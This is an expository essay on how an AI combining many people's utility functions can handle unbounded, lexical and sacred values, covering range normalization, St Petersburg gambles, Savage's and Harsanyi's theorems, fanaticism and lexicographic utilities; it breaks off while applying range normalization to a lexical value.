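# Unbounded, lexical and sacred values when an AI combines many people's utilities

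## How utilities are put on a common scale, and which values do not fit

Preference aggregation is the task of turning what several people want into one ranking of outcomes. Economists and philosophers have long studied it with governments and committees in mind. An AI that acts for a household, a company or a country has the same task, and it needs an answer exact enough to compute. The usual approach is to write each person's preferences as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and add the numbers across people. The total is the shared objective, which the AI maximizes on behalf of the group.

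Adding people's utilities makes sense only once they are on a common scale. The usual scale gives each person's worst outcome a 0 and their best outcome a 1. It fails for someone who wants money, or saved lives, without limit, because she has no best outcome to score at 1. It also fails for someone who holds that one thing outranks every amount of everything else. Some methods can include such people, but they differ greatly in how much influence they give them.

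### Utility functions and their arbitrary units

The modern notion of utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 defined it in terms of choices between gambles. Suppose a man would rather spend a week at sea than at home, and at home than in hospital. To put numbers on this ranking, we offer him a choice between the week at home for certain and a lottery ticket that gives him the week at sea with probability p and the week in hospital otherwise. At p = 0.99 he takes the ticket, at p = 0.1 he stays at home, and somewhere in between he is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, then on a scale where hospital is 0 and sea is 1, home is 0.7.

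Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for all outcomes at once if a person's choices meet a few conditions. He must be able to compare any two gambles, and his preferences must not run in a circle. Mixing the same third gamble into two others must not reverse his preference between them. There must also always be a tipping point like the 0.7 above, a condition called continuity. He then prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's number times its probability.

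The numbers 20, 90 and 120 predict exactly the same choices as 0, 0.7 and 1, since 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 is 90. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) states the general rule that multiplying a utility function by any positive number and adding any constant leaves the preferences unchanged. The zero point and unit of a utility scale are therefore arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

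The choice of zero point and unit does no harm when only one person's utilities are involved. When several people's utilities are added, the zero point still doesn't matter, because adding a constant to one person's numbers changes the total for every outcome equally. But the choice of unit can change which outcome has the highest total. Suppose Ruth's utilities for two plans are 1 and 0, and Omar's are 0 and 0.8. The first plan wins by 1 to 0.8. Doubling Omar's numbers doesn't change his preferences, but it makes the second plan win by 1.6 to 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) point out that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea is twice as large for Alice as the gap between beer and vodka is for Bob.

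John Harsanyi showed in 1955, in the best-known theorem on the subject, that if a group and all its members maximize expected utility, and the group never goes against a unanimous preference, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members'. The theorem does not fix the weights, so it does not put the utilities on a common scale. Brandl (2020) notes in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* that this freedom can make the theorem vacuous. When there are at least as many people as outcomes, their utility functions are typically so varied that any group utility function is some linear combination of them.

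### Range normalization

The standard way to settle the unit is range normalization, which economists also call the zero-one rule. Each person's utility u becomes a score:

score(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u)

Each person's worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1, except that someone indifferent between all outcomes scores 0 throughout. Any constant added to u cancels in the numerator, and any multiplier cancels between numerator and denominator, so the man with the numbers 20, 90 and 120 gets 0, 0.7 and 1 back. The shared objective is then the sum of everybody's scores. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) named this rule in *Relative Utilitarianism* and showed that it is the only one that satisfies a weakened version of the axioms Kenneth Arrow used to derive his impossibility theorem.

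Peitler and Schlag (2024) derive the same sum more easily in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. The core of their proof uses one outcome for each member of the group, which is best for that member and worst for everyone else. A rule that may not favour anyone by name must rank all these outcomes as equal. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If those utilities are scored from 0 to 1, the sum for each outcome is the weight of the member it is best for, so the weights must be equal.

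*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the more practical reasons computer scientists give for equal ranges. Equal ranges resemble one person, one vote. They also prevent a crude kind of cheating. Under a raw sum, an agent who reports the highest utilities for all items gets all of them, but with a fixed range, an agent gains nothing by scaling up all its reports. Aziz also gives a guarantee that requires no comparison between people. If an outcome reaches 90% of the largest possible normalized total, no alternative would leave everyone at least as well off, and someone better off, even after each person lost a tenth of their utility from it.

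People can still lie in subtler ways, but doing so is risky. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) analyses a closely related rule, which rescales each person's values for a set of goods to sum to a constant and then gives each good to whoever values it most. A person who overstates the value of one good has to understate another and may then lose it, so no misreport is safe for someone who does not know what the others have reported.

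Some theorists dispute that a common range is the fair choice. Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as setting each person's worst outcome to 0 and making their utilities sum to 1. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to equalize the variance, which measures how widely a person's utilities are spread across all the options, because the range depends only on the highest and lowest utilities.

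Equal say, on either definition, does not guarantee that everyone gains from taking part. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives a two-player example in which the variance rule picks an outcome worth −1 to the first player and 3 to the second, when both would have had 0 without a compromise. Range normalization picks the same outcome in this example.

### Worst and best among what?

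The formula needs a minimum and a maximum, which must be taken over some set of outcomes. This set could be limited to the outcomes the AI could bring about, called the attainable set, or widened to include every conceivable outcome.

Peitler and Schlag take an example from the economist David Pearce that supports scaling utilities over a wide set of outcomes. Five kindergarten children face two options. Under one, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth lives. If each child's utility is scaled over these two options alone, every child has one outcome at 0 and the other at 1, so the extra toys win by four to one. If the scales also cover outcomes in which one of the other four dies instead, the difference between 1,000 and 1,001 toys shrinks to almost nothing for those four, and the total favors the option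 in which the fifth child lives.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also argue against rescaling utilities separately for each decision. Doing so can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and then C over A, and it cannot show that a decision matters much more to one party than to another. They concede that a wider scale is harder to use, because one must know roughly where an option lies among all the options that could ever arise.

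When utilities are normalized over a wide set of options, options that nobody would choose can change the result, a defect that *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces back to Arrow in 1951. Suppose plan X gives Ruth 10 and Omar 0, and plan Y gives Ruth 0 and Omar 10. If each person's utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the plans tie with a total of 1 each. Suppose the set also includes option Z, worth −90 to Ruth and 0 to Omar. Nobody would choose Z, because it is worse for Ruth than either plan and no better for Omar. But it widens Ruth's range from 10 to 100, so her 10-point preference for X over Y counts for only 0.1, and Y wins by 1.9 to 1.

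Brandl quotes Dhillon and Mertens, who say the set of alternatives should contain each person's best and worst, "limited only by feasibility and justice". This advice is sensible as long as each person has a best and a worst alternative.

### Ana, Ben and a value with no price

Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of a resource to divide between Ana and Ben. Ana's utility is the number of units she gets, so the thousandth is worth as much to her as the first. Ben's utility is 1 − exp(−y/10), where y is the number of units he gets. His utility is 0.63 at 10 units, 0.86 at 20, and 0.993 at 50, where he has hardly anything left to gain.

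Ben's utility can be put on the common scale, although it never quite reaches 1 however much he gets. With an unlimited supply he would have no best outcome, so the formula would have no maximum to use. It can use the supremum instead, which is the smallest number his utility never exceeds, and at the lower end the infimum, which is the largest number his utility never falls below. Ben's upper endpoint is then 1, and his utility can come as close to it as anyone likes. Peitler and Schlag extend their theorem to infinite sets of options in this way, with the example of a person whose utility takes every value from 0 up to but not including 1.

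Ana's utility is unbounded over all the quantities she can conceive of, but bounded over the attainable set. The AI has 1,000 units, so her range is 1,000 and each unit adds 0.001 to her score. The formula works, although it ties her influence to the size of the stock. If the AI had 10,000 units, each one given to Ana would count a tenth as much, even though her tastes hadn't changed, while a unit given to Ben would count the same as before. Those who scale over everything conceivable, for reasons like the one about the kindergarten, can't use the formula for Ana because her utility has no maximum over that set.

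The formula fails if Ana's utility is unbounded even over the attainable set. That cannot happen with a fixed stock, but it can if an AI's output could grow without limit. Let M be the difference in utility between Ana's best and worst attainable outcomes. A change worth d units to her moves the shared objective by d/M, which falls towards zero as M grows, however large d is. To outweigh someone else's loss of 0.1 on the common scale, Ana's gain must exceed 0.1 × M. That threshold is 100 units when M is 1,000 and 100,000 units when M is a million, and in the limit no finite gain is enough. Someone whose utility has no upper bound therefore ends up with no weight in any choice between finite outcomes, and the same happens to someone whose utility has no lower bound.

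Replacing the range by the variance does not rescue her. If all amounts from 0 to M count equally as options, the standard deviation is about 0.29 × M, which grows just as fast. Nor do the axioms behind relative utilitarianism offer guidance, since Peitler and Schlag apply theirs only where everyone has a best and a worst alternative, and Brandl admits only bounded utility functions from the start. (Unbounded utility also leads to paradoxes about gambles, even for a person living alone.)

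Ana will trade anything for enough of something else, but a person with a lexical value will not, because any amount of that value, however small, outweighs every amount of some other. Suppose a woman prefers even the slightest chance of saving a life to any sum of money. If her utility is 0 for nothing, 1 for one dollar and some large number L for a saved life, then a gamble that saves the life with probability q has expected utility q × L. This is less than 1 when q is smaller than 1/L, so with these utilities she would take the dollar. But she prefers the gamble at every q above zero, so no finite L is large enough. An infinite L also fails, because a 1% chance and a 99% chance of saving the life would both have infinite expected utility, and she is not indifferent between them. As *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* explains for the similar case of a long and happy life,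 such a preference violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's postulates. Continuity requires some probability at which she is indifferent between the gamble and the dollar, and there is none. A single real number for each outcome therefore cannot represent her preferences, but two numbers can, if the second is compared only when the first are equal.

Her lexical value and Ana's unbounded utility are independent conditions. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* observes that one outcome can be infinitely better than another and still be the best possible, whereas unbounded utility means that there is no best outcome. Shrinking the attainable set does not make a lexical value fit the common scale. Suppose the AI can save at most one life and pay out at most $999. Scoring a life at 1,000 and a dollar at 1 then ranks every certain outcome as she does. But a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the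 life scores 0.5, less than a single dollar, even though she would prefer the chance.

The zero-one scale can also give too much weight to values that override others. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show this with moral theories instead of people, which poses the same mathematical problem. Sophie gives 99% credence to a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% to an absolutist theory on which every lie is wrong. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. The absolutist theory sorts nearly everything into two classes, permitted and forbidden, so the lie moves its score by the entire range. Saving a family of five moves the utilitarian score by roughly 5 in 20 billion. The combined score therefore favors not lying, and would do so even if Sophie's credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%. Many people call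 some of their values sacred, meaning that they refuse to trade them for money. It is an empirical question whether they would hold to those values at every probability and every price, as strict lexicality requires.

### The repairs

Two of the three main proposals for Ana are truncation and a bounded transformation. Truncation caps her utility and counts everything above the cap as equal to it. With a cap at 100 units, the AI treats her as no better off with 500 than with 100. A bounded transformation maps her utility onto a curve that keeps rising but levels off, much as Ben's naturally does, so more is always better for her, but by less and less.

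A reference range leaves Ana's utility unchanged but changes the two outcomes that fix the scale. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes relative utilitarianism as scaling between a "good" option and a "bad" one, generally the best and the worst. They need not be the extremes. For example, one could set the difference between receiving nothing and receiving 50 units to 1 for both Ana and Ben, and let Ana's score rise above 1 when she receives more than 50. *Quantifying Inefficiency* mentions a related proposal in the literature, which makes everyone's marginal utility, the gain from a little more, equal at a poverty line.

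Neither a cap, a curve nor a reference range works as it stands for the woman who will not trade lives for money. A cap and a curve both need a real-valued utility, which she does not have. With a reference range, the scores depend on the two reference outcomes. If those outcomes differ in lives saved, any amount of money scores zero. If they differ only in money, a life has no finite score.

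## What the theorems say about utility without an upper or lower limit

Ana can have unbounded utility and still meet all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, as long as each of her gambles has finitely many outcomes. The best-known difficulty comes from a gamble with infinitely many outcomes.

### The St Petersburg gamble

Ana tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, she wins 2^n units. The chance of this is 1/2^n, so each possible n adds 2^n × 1/2^n = 1 to the expected payoff, and the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Ana should therefore give up all the units she owns, however many, for a single play. Yet half the time she would win only 2 units, and she would win more than 1,000 less than once in 500 plays.

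Daniel Bernoulli's answer, published in 1738, was that extra money matters less the more one has. If utility is the logarithm of the payoff, the gamble is worth exactly as much as 4 units for certain. But if the prize with probability 1/2^n is raised to e^(2^n) units, its logarithm is 2^n and the expected utility is infinite again. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace the general point back at least to Karl Menger in 1934. If a utility function has no upper bound, then for every n some prize has a utility of at least 2^n, and a gamble that offers each of these prizes with probability 1/2^n has infinite expected utility. Ben avoids this problem because his utility never exceeds 1, so the expected utility of any gamble he faces can't exceed 1 either.

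An infinite expected utility is a poor guide to choice. A gamble that always yields one unit more than the St Petersburg gamble is presumably better, but its expected utility is also infinite. Utility without a lower limit has the same problem, since a gamble in which the player loses 2^n units has an expected utility of minus infinity.

### Why Savage's axioms imply a bound

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from a person's preferences between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every way the world might be. He and Peter Fishburn later discovered that his axioms imply upper and lower limits on utility, as Wakker (1993) recounts in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*.

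Suppose, for contradiction, that utility has no upper bound, and let G be a St Petersburg gamble with prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in utility. Let G+ be the same gamble, except that it pays 4 instead of 2 when the first toss is heads. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a preference between two acts depends only on the cases where they differ, so G+ is strictly better than G. A version of G that stops after n tosses, and pays nothing if no heads has come up, has an expected utility of n, and G is at least as good as this version. Since n can be as large as we like, G is better than any single prize, including every prize that G+ could pay. Under Savage's seventh axiom, an act preferred to every possible outcome of another act is at least as good as that act. G is therefore at least as good as G+, which contradicts the earlier result that G+ is strictly better.

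Wakker attributes the problem to completeness, the requirement that a person rank every act anyone could define, including G and G+. His theorem relaxes only completeness and keeps the rest of Savage's postulates. The seventh axiom can seem responsible because it extends the theory to acts with infinitely many outcomes. Others have blamed the sixth, which requires that events can be split into ever less probable ones.

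Wakker replaces it with a condition called truncation-continuity. Suppose a person strictly prefers one gamble to another that has only finitely many outcomes. She must then still prefer the first gamble when all its prizes above some sufficiently high level are lowered to that level. A matching condition covers very bad outcomes. Wakker also requires each gamble under consideration to be exactly as good as some gamble with finitely many outcomes, which excludes G.

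Unbounded utility then causes no contradiction, provided every gamble has a finite expected utility. Suppose a gamble pays 2^n units with probability 1/3^n for each positive whole number n, and otherwise nothing. It has no largest prize, but its expected payoff is 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2, so Ana can value it at 2 units. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes another set of axioms for the same purpose, and compares the excluded gambles to functions that have no integral, which are accepted because nobody requires every function to have one.

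### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas derive a paradox from gambles with a single prize, so excluding infinite gambles does not remove every problem. A dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on.

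| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.00005 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of a percent, so refusing any one of them seems overcautious. But someone who accepts 50,000 trades gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

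Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. A theory is timid if, however small a drop in probability we choose, there are cases where no increase in the prize makes up for it. A theory is reckless, or fanatical as other writers call it, if it ranks a tiny chance of a large enough prize above any certain good, however tiny the chance. A theory is intransitive if it ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough prize always makes up for a small enough drop in probability, and finitely many such drops lead from certainty to any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, it ranks the last gamble above the certain good at the start, so it is reckless.

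Whether someone who maximizes expected utility is fanatical or timid depends on whether their utility has an upper bound. Ana is fanatical because hers has none. For any good x and any probability p above zero, some prize is worth more than 1/p times as much as x to her, so she prefers a chance p of that prize to x for certain. Ben is timid because his utility has a bound, and once a prize is near it, no better prize can add enough utility to make up for a lower probability.

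Timidity has drawbacks of its own, and any cap or bounded curve shares them. Suppose a mechanism has a 10% chance of activating, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer changes it to save 10,000 lives, except that one activation in a hundred saves only 999. She then changes it to save 100,000, or 998 in the bad case. After 1,000 such changes, it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives, and otherwise saves nobody. Every change looks like a clear improvement, but anyone who holds a timid theory must reject some sequence of this kind.

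A bound can also distort choices between gambles with even odds. If 10^10 happy years bring a person close to her upper limit, she will refuse to raise the prize for heads on a coin toss from 10^10 to 10^80 happy years if doing so adds one more second of misery on tails.

Beckstead and Thomas find a lower bound even harder to accept than an upper one, because further years of a bad life do not seem any less bad than earlier ones. A person near a lower bound would risk vastly more suffering for a slightly better chance of escaping their suffering.

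### Conflicts with dominance

The case against unbounded utility rests on principles that require people to prefer what is better in every case. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Lin, who values dollars as Ana values units and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble. A stranger in Long Beach offers to swap it for a ticket to a second, independent St Petersburg gamble and to add $100. The ride there costs only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the second gamble has paid $16. Her own gamble is still undecided, and her ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and returns home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the second gamble had paid, so she was certain to end up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home.

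Lin breaks what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It says that if one option is at least as good as another given every possible answer to some question, and better given at least one answer, then the first option is better overall, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. Savage's own principle covers only questions with finitely many answers. Its defenders argue that people who break it choose strategies that are sure to turn out worse, pay to avoid information, and ignore advisers who share their goals and know more. Lin does all of these things, so Russell and Isaacs think that anyone persuaded by these arguments in the finite case should accept the infinite one. Given complete and transitive preferences, the countable principle rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last. This excludes Ana but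 leaves room for some lexical values.

Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives a contradiction without assuming a utility function, completeness or transitivity. The argument uses a baseline outcome and an endless series of prizes, each worse than an even chance of the next prize or the baseline. A lottery gives the baseline with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on. Suppose the baseline is replaced by an even chance of the baseline or the first prize, the first prize by an even chance of the baseline or the second, and so on. Every replacement is an improvement, but the total probability of each outcome stays the same, so the result is the original lottery. A principle that lets infinitely many improvements add up to an improvement therefore implies that this lottery is better than itself.

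The conflict becomes worse when outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Consider a lottery with utilities 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, at probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The terms of its expected utility are 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875 and so on. If we pair the first term with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair has a negative sum, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. If we instead leave the first term alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first term and every pair's sum are positive, so the lottery seems better than nothing.

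All these arguments depend on lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. Some readers of Christiano's post replied that a person can keep unbounded utility if extremely good and bad outcomes are improbable enough, which is in effect Wakker's solution. Christiano answered that his own beliefs do not meet this condition, because his expected number of happy people diverges, like the expected payoff of the St Petersburg gamble. One reader added that an AI could have the same problem, because if it gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer could generate, it must give some to a St Petersburg gamble in whatever it values.

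### The defence of fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson argued in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that fanaticism is more plausible than the consequences of rejecting it. One of his arguments resembles the devil's trades. Another is that for people who reject fanaticism, what they should do now must depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas similarly argue that if the total value of the world has an upper bound, and enough good lives in distant galaxies have brought it close to that bound, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value.

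Wilkinson adds that opponents of fanaticism must sometimes rank gambles one way even though they already know they would rank them another way after learning more. Fanatics have the same problem, because Lin knew before she left home that she would refuse the swap once she learned the result.

A second reply concerns infinite prizes. A fanatic about years of life prefers any chance, however small, of a long enough finite life to a guaranteed hundred years. Since an infinite life is better still, Beckstead and Thomas conclude that she would also take any chance of an infinite life over any finite one. They imagine a civilization that could build a utopia but devotes nearly all its resources to research into infinite payoffs, because it never becomes completely certain that such payoffs are impossible.

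Rounding very small probabilities down to zero would avoid fanaticism without limiting utility, but the result depends on how finely one describes outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be described as countless slightly different decades, each with a tiny probability, and the rule could discard them all. A refined version ignores only the extreme ends of a gamble's range of payoffs. Under that version, saving one life with a probability just above the threshold can rank above saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below it.

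Intuition is a weak guide to whether utility should be unbounded. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than others offered to save 2,000. People this insensitive to scale will find it strange to stake much on a small chance of an enormous good, whether or not it is a mistake. Russell and Isaacs are also unsure of their own conclusion. They discuss a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension to his life. His preferences are unbounded, yet they seem perfectly sensible.

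### One unbounded member in a sum

One person whose utility has no upper bound can make a group's shared objective fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas show this using the weighted sum from Harsanyi's theorem, while discussing someone who is unsure which theory of value is true. They assume that the combined ranking prefers any option that is better for one member and worse for none, which makes every weight positive. If one member's utility has no upper bound and the others' are bounded, the sum has no upper bound either, and the combined ranking is fanatical. With several unbounded members, the ranking might not be fanatical if one person's losses cancel another's gains.

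Suppose an AI maximizes the expected total of the scores it gives to Ana and a million other people. The others' scores run from 0 to 1, while Ana's has a fixed unit and no maximum. One plan gives each of the others a score of 1 and Ana a score of 0. The second plan gives the others 0 and has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving Ana a score of X, and otherwise gives her 0. The first plan totals 1,000,000 and the second has an expected total of X/10^9, so the AI chooses the second whenever X is above 10^15. A million people then get the lowest possible score instead of the highest, and almost certainly nobody gains. Cutting Ana's weight to a millionth of each other person's only raises the threshold to 10^21.

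A person whose utility has no lower limit could block the first plan in the same way. A one-in-a-billion risk of pushing his score below −10^15 would outweigh raising everyone else from 0 to 1. If the group contains both him and Ana, the shared objective is unbounded in both directions, so Christiano's stronger result applies even though neither person's own utility is unbounded in both directions.

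A small stock of resources removes the danger only if the AI is certain that the stock will stay small. If Ana's score rises by 1 for every 50 units and the AI has 1,000 units, she can never score above 20, and a one-in-a-billion chance of that adds almost nothing to the total. But if the AI gave a one-in-a-billion probability to a technology that could make more than 5 × 10^16 units for her, pursuing it would be worth sacrificing the other million.

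Range normalization had the opposite fault, because it gave Ana no say when her attainable range was infinite. No fixed weight avoids both faults, since at any positive weight a large enough prize for her outweighs everyone else.

Bounding each person's utility also bounds the total if the number of people is fixed, because a million scores between 0 and 1 cannot sum to more than a million. The total has no such limit if the AI can keep adding people. In infinite groups, even ex ante Pareto becomes doubtful. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, show that a principle favouring what is better for everyone can then conflict with one favouring what is sure to turn out better, and that many theories besides utilitarianism face this problem.

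### May the AI bound her utility because it is irrational?

One way to protect the other million would be to declare unbounded utility irrational and give Ana a bounded utility function, but the theorems support this less well than it may appear. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions allow unbounded utility when gambles have finitely many outcomes. Savage's axioms rule it out only because they require a ranking of every conceivable act. Russell and Isaacs's argument against it relies on complete and transitive preferences and their infinite sure-thing principle, and Christiano's relies on a dominance principle for infinite mixtures. The devil's trades require none of these assumptions, but they show only that bounded and unbounded utility both have drawbacks.

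Ana can reasonably reject the premises. She may decline to rank St Petersburg gambles because nobody with finite resources could pay every prize. Christiano replies that she should still give some probability to facing one. She may also deny, as some philosophers do, that a series of choices can be irrational when each choice in it is reasonable. Russell and Isaacs object that this would also undermine Savage's principle, but they call it entirely reasonable to be suspicious of their own. An AI that overrode Ana because of these axioms would be taking a side in an open dispute.

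Even if Ana's preferences were irrational, that wouldn't justify the AI in rewriting them. Economists have known since Maurice Allais's work in 1953 that many people break the sure-thing principle when choosing between simple gambles. If that justified replacing their utility functions, an AI could replace almost anyone's. The theorems also don't determine which bounded function to use, and the choice matters in everyday cases. Ana prefers a 1% chance of 1,000 units to 9 units for certain, since the chance is worth 10 to her. If the AI used Ben's curve for her, the chance would score 0.01 and the 9 units 0.59. The AI would then give her the 9 units, even though her choice involves no infinite gamble and the theorems provide no objection to it.

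If nobody else cares about the outcome, that decision also violates ex ante Pareto, because the only person affected prefers the gamble. By Harsanyi's theorem, an AI that maximizes expected utility, gives Ana some weight and always respects unanimous preferences will be fanatical if she is the only unbounded member. Bounding her utility avoids the fanaticism but gives up ex ante Pareto. Someone who wants life without any upper limit rejects such a correction, writing "The utility function is not up for grabs" in a comment quoted under Christiano's post.

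Fairness to the other members is a better reason to limit Ana's utility than her supposed irrationality. Even if nothing is wrong with her preferences, the others can object to losing everything for a one-in-a-billion chance of enriching her. But this reason applies only when pursuing her gains could harm the others, so it doesn't justify overruling her about gambles that affect only her. An AI could use her own utility function for private choices and a bounded one for shared choices, but it would then no longer be maximizing a single shared objective.

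## What the theorems say about values that override all others

Clara wants as much of an old forest as possible to stay standing. She also likes money, but no sum would make up for losing even the smallest part of the forest. Ana's unbounded utility was compatible with all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for gambles with finitely many outcomes, but Clara's preferences violate one of them, continuity, even in gambles with only two outcomes.

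### Continuity and its failure

Continuity, also known as the Archimedean axiom, applies when a person prefers L to M and M to N. *Measure of Morality* (2025) formulates it as requiring some probability α, strictly between 0 and 1, at which M is exactly as good as a gamble that gives L with probability α and N otherwise. Suppose L is the whole forest plus $100, M is the whole forest and no money, and N is no forest and no money. Clara ranks them in that order. But at every α below 1 the gamble risks the forest for $100, so she prefers M, and no α makes her indifferent.

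Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable person must satisfy continuity. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, thinks it far from obvious that they must, because many people believe a minor benefit never justifies a risk of severe harm, however unlikely the harm. But most people will drive across town to save a few dollars, although the trip slightly raises their chance of dying. Experiments cannot easily settle the matter, because nobody can test every probability between 0 and 1. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, note that this makes it doubtful whether continuity belongs in a theory of how people actually choose.

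Even without gambles, no assignment of one number to each outcome can represent Clara's ranking. Gérard Debreu proved this in 1954 for lexical orderings of two goods that vary continuously. Suppose Clara had a utility function. For each share x of the forest, she prefers x with $1 to x with nothing, so some rational number lies between the utilities of those two outcomes. She also prefers any larger share with no money to x with $1, so the gaps for different shares never overlap, and each share needs a different rational number. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers, so this is impossible and Clara has no utility function.

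The proof does not apply when the overriding good comes in whole units. Smith discusses the view that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. If one headache scores −1, two score −1.5, three score −1.75 and so on, the total never reaches −2, so a death scored at −2 is worse than any number of headaches. Smith objects that this scoring values different people's wellbeing differently. It also gives the wrong ranking when outcomes are uncertain, because a 40% risk of a death scores −0.8, which is better than the −1 for one certain headache.

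Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if a person's preferences meet all the conditions of expected utility theory except continuity, a list of numbers for each outcome can represent them. A gamble's expected utility is the entry-by-entry average of its outcomes' lists. Lists are compared like words in a dictionary, by the first entry where they differ. Under the rule for two-number lists in Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?*, (x₁, y₁) is at least as good as (x₂, y₂) if x₁ is greater than x₂, or if x₁ equals x₂ and y₁ is at least y₂. Clara's list has the share of the forest first and dollars second, so the whole forest with no money, (1, 0), beats a sure $100 with a 1% risk of losing the forest, (0.99, 100).

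Utilities written as lists can rank risks that infinite utilities would treat as equal. Smith describes a doctor with three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but kill the patient with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If death had infinite disutility, all three drugs would have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the doctor would have no reason to pick the safest. With lists, the drugs' expected utilities differ in the first entry, so the third drug ranks highest.

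Clara's lists imply no exchange rate between forest and dollars. Adding 5,000 times the first entry to the second turns (1, 0) and (0.99, 100) into (1, 5,000) and (0.99, 5,050) but leaves every comparison unchanged. More elaborate lists can describe people with several overriding values. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) gives the example of someone who values both fame and love infinitely more than money. She cannot rank one unit of fame against one unit of love, but she prefers two units of either to one of the other.

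### Harsanyi's theorem without continuity

A version of Harsanyi's theorem holds without continuity, with lists in place of single numbers. McCarthy and colleagues (2020) assume a single standard for how good a prospect is for anyone who faces it, and a group ranking that treats all members alike. The group's ranking then satisfies continuity exactly when the individual standard does. If the standard satisfies independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing in a third gamble, the group ranks gambles by the expected sum of its members' lists. So if the standard ranks an extra day of life above any amount of money, the group ranks an extra day for one member above all the money the group could have.

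Clara and Ben do not share such a standard. The 2019 companion paper by McCarthy and colleagues covers their case, because it lets each member have their own preferences and makes no comparisons between people. If a finite group and its members all satisfy independence, and the group respects unanimous preferences, then the shared ranking is again a sum of the members' utilities.

Harsanyi's theorem left the weights open. Without continuity, the place of each person's utility in the list is open too. At least three shared rankings respect every preference on which Clara and Ben agree:

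| First entry | Second entry | Third entry | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest + Ben's utility | Clara's money | none | The forest has a price in gains to Ben, and Clara's money only breaks ties |
| Forest | Clara's money + Ben's utility | none | The smallest gain for the forest outranks everything Ben wants |
| Ben's utility | Forest | Clara's money | The smallest gain for Ben outranks the whole forest |

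The theorem does not choose among these three, and they could hardly differ more in how much influence they give Clara.

A single-number objective cannot respect Clara's preferences even when she is the only person affected. Suppose it gives weight A to the whole forest and weight B to all the money she could get. If B is positive, then felling a share of the forest smaller than B/A and giving her all the money raises the total, although she objects and nobody else cares. If B is zero, the AI is indifferent about whether she gets money, even when giving it to her would harm nobody. An AI that uses a single number therefore violates ex ante Pareto in one of these two ways.

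### What range normalization does to Clara

Range normalization works only with numbers, so it has to approximate Clara's lists. Let s be the share of the forest that stands and g her money as a share of the most she could get, so that each can run from 0 to 1 whatever the other is. Write her utility as M × s + g, where M says how many times as much the whole forest matters to her as all the money. The lowest value is 0 and the highest is M + 1, so her score is:

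score = (M × s + g) / (M + 1)

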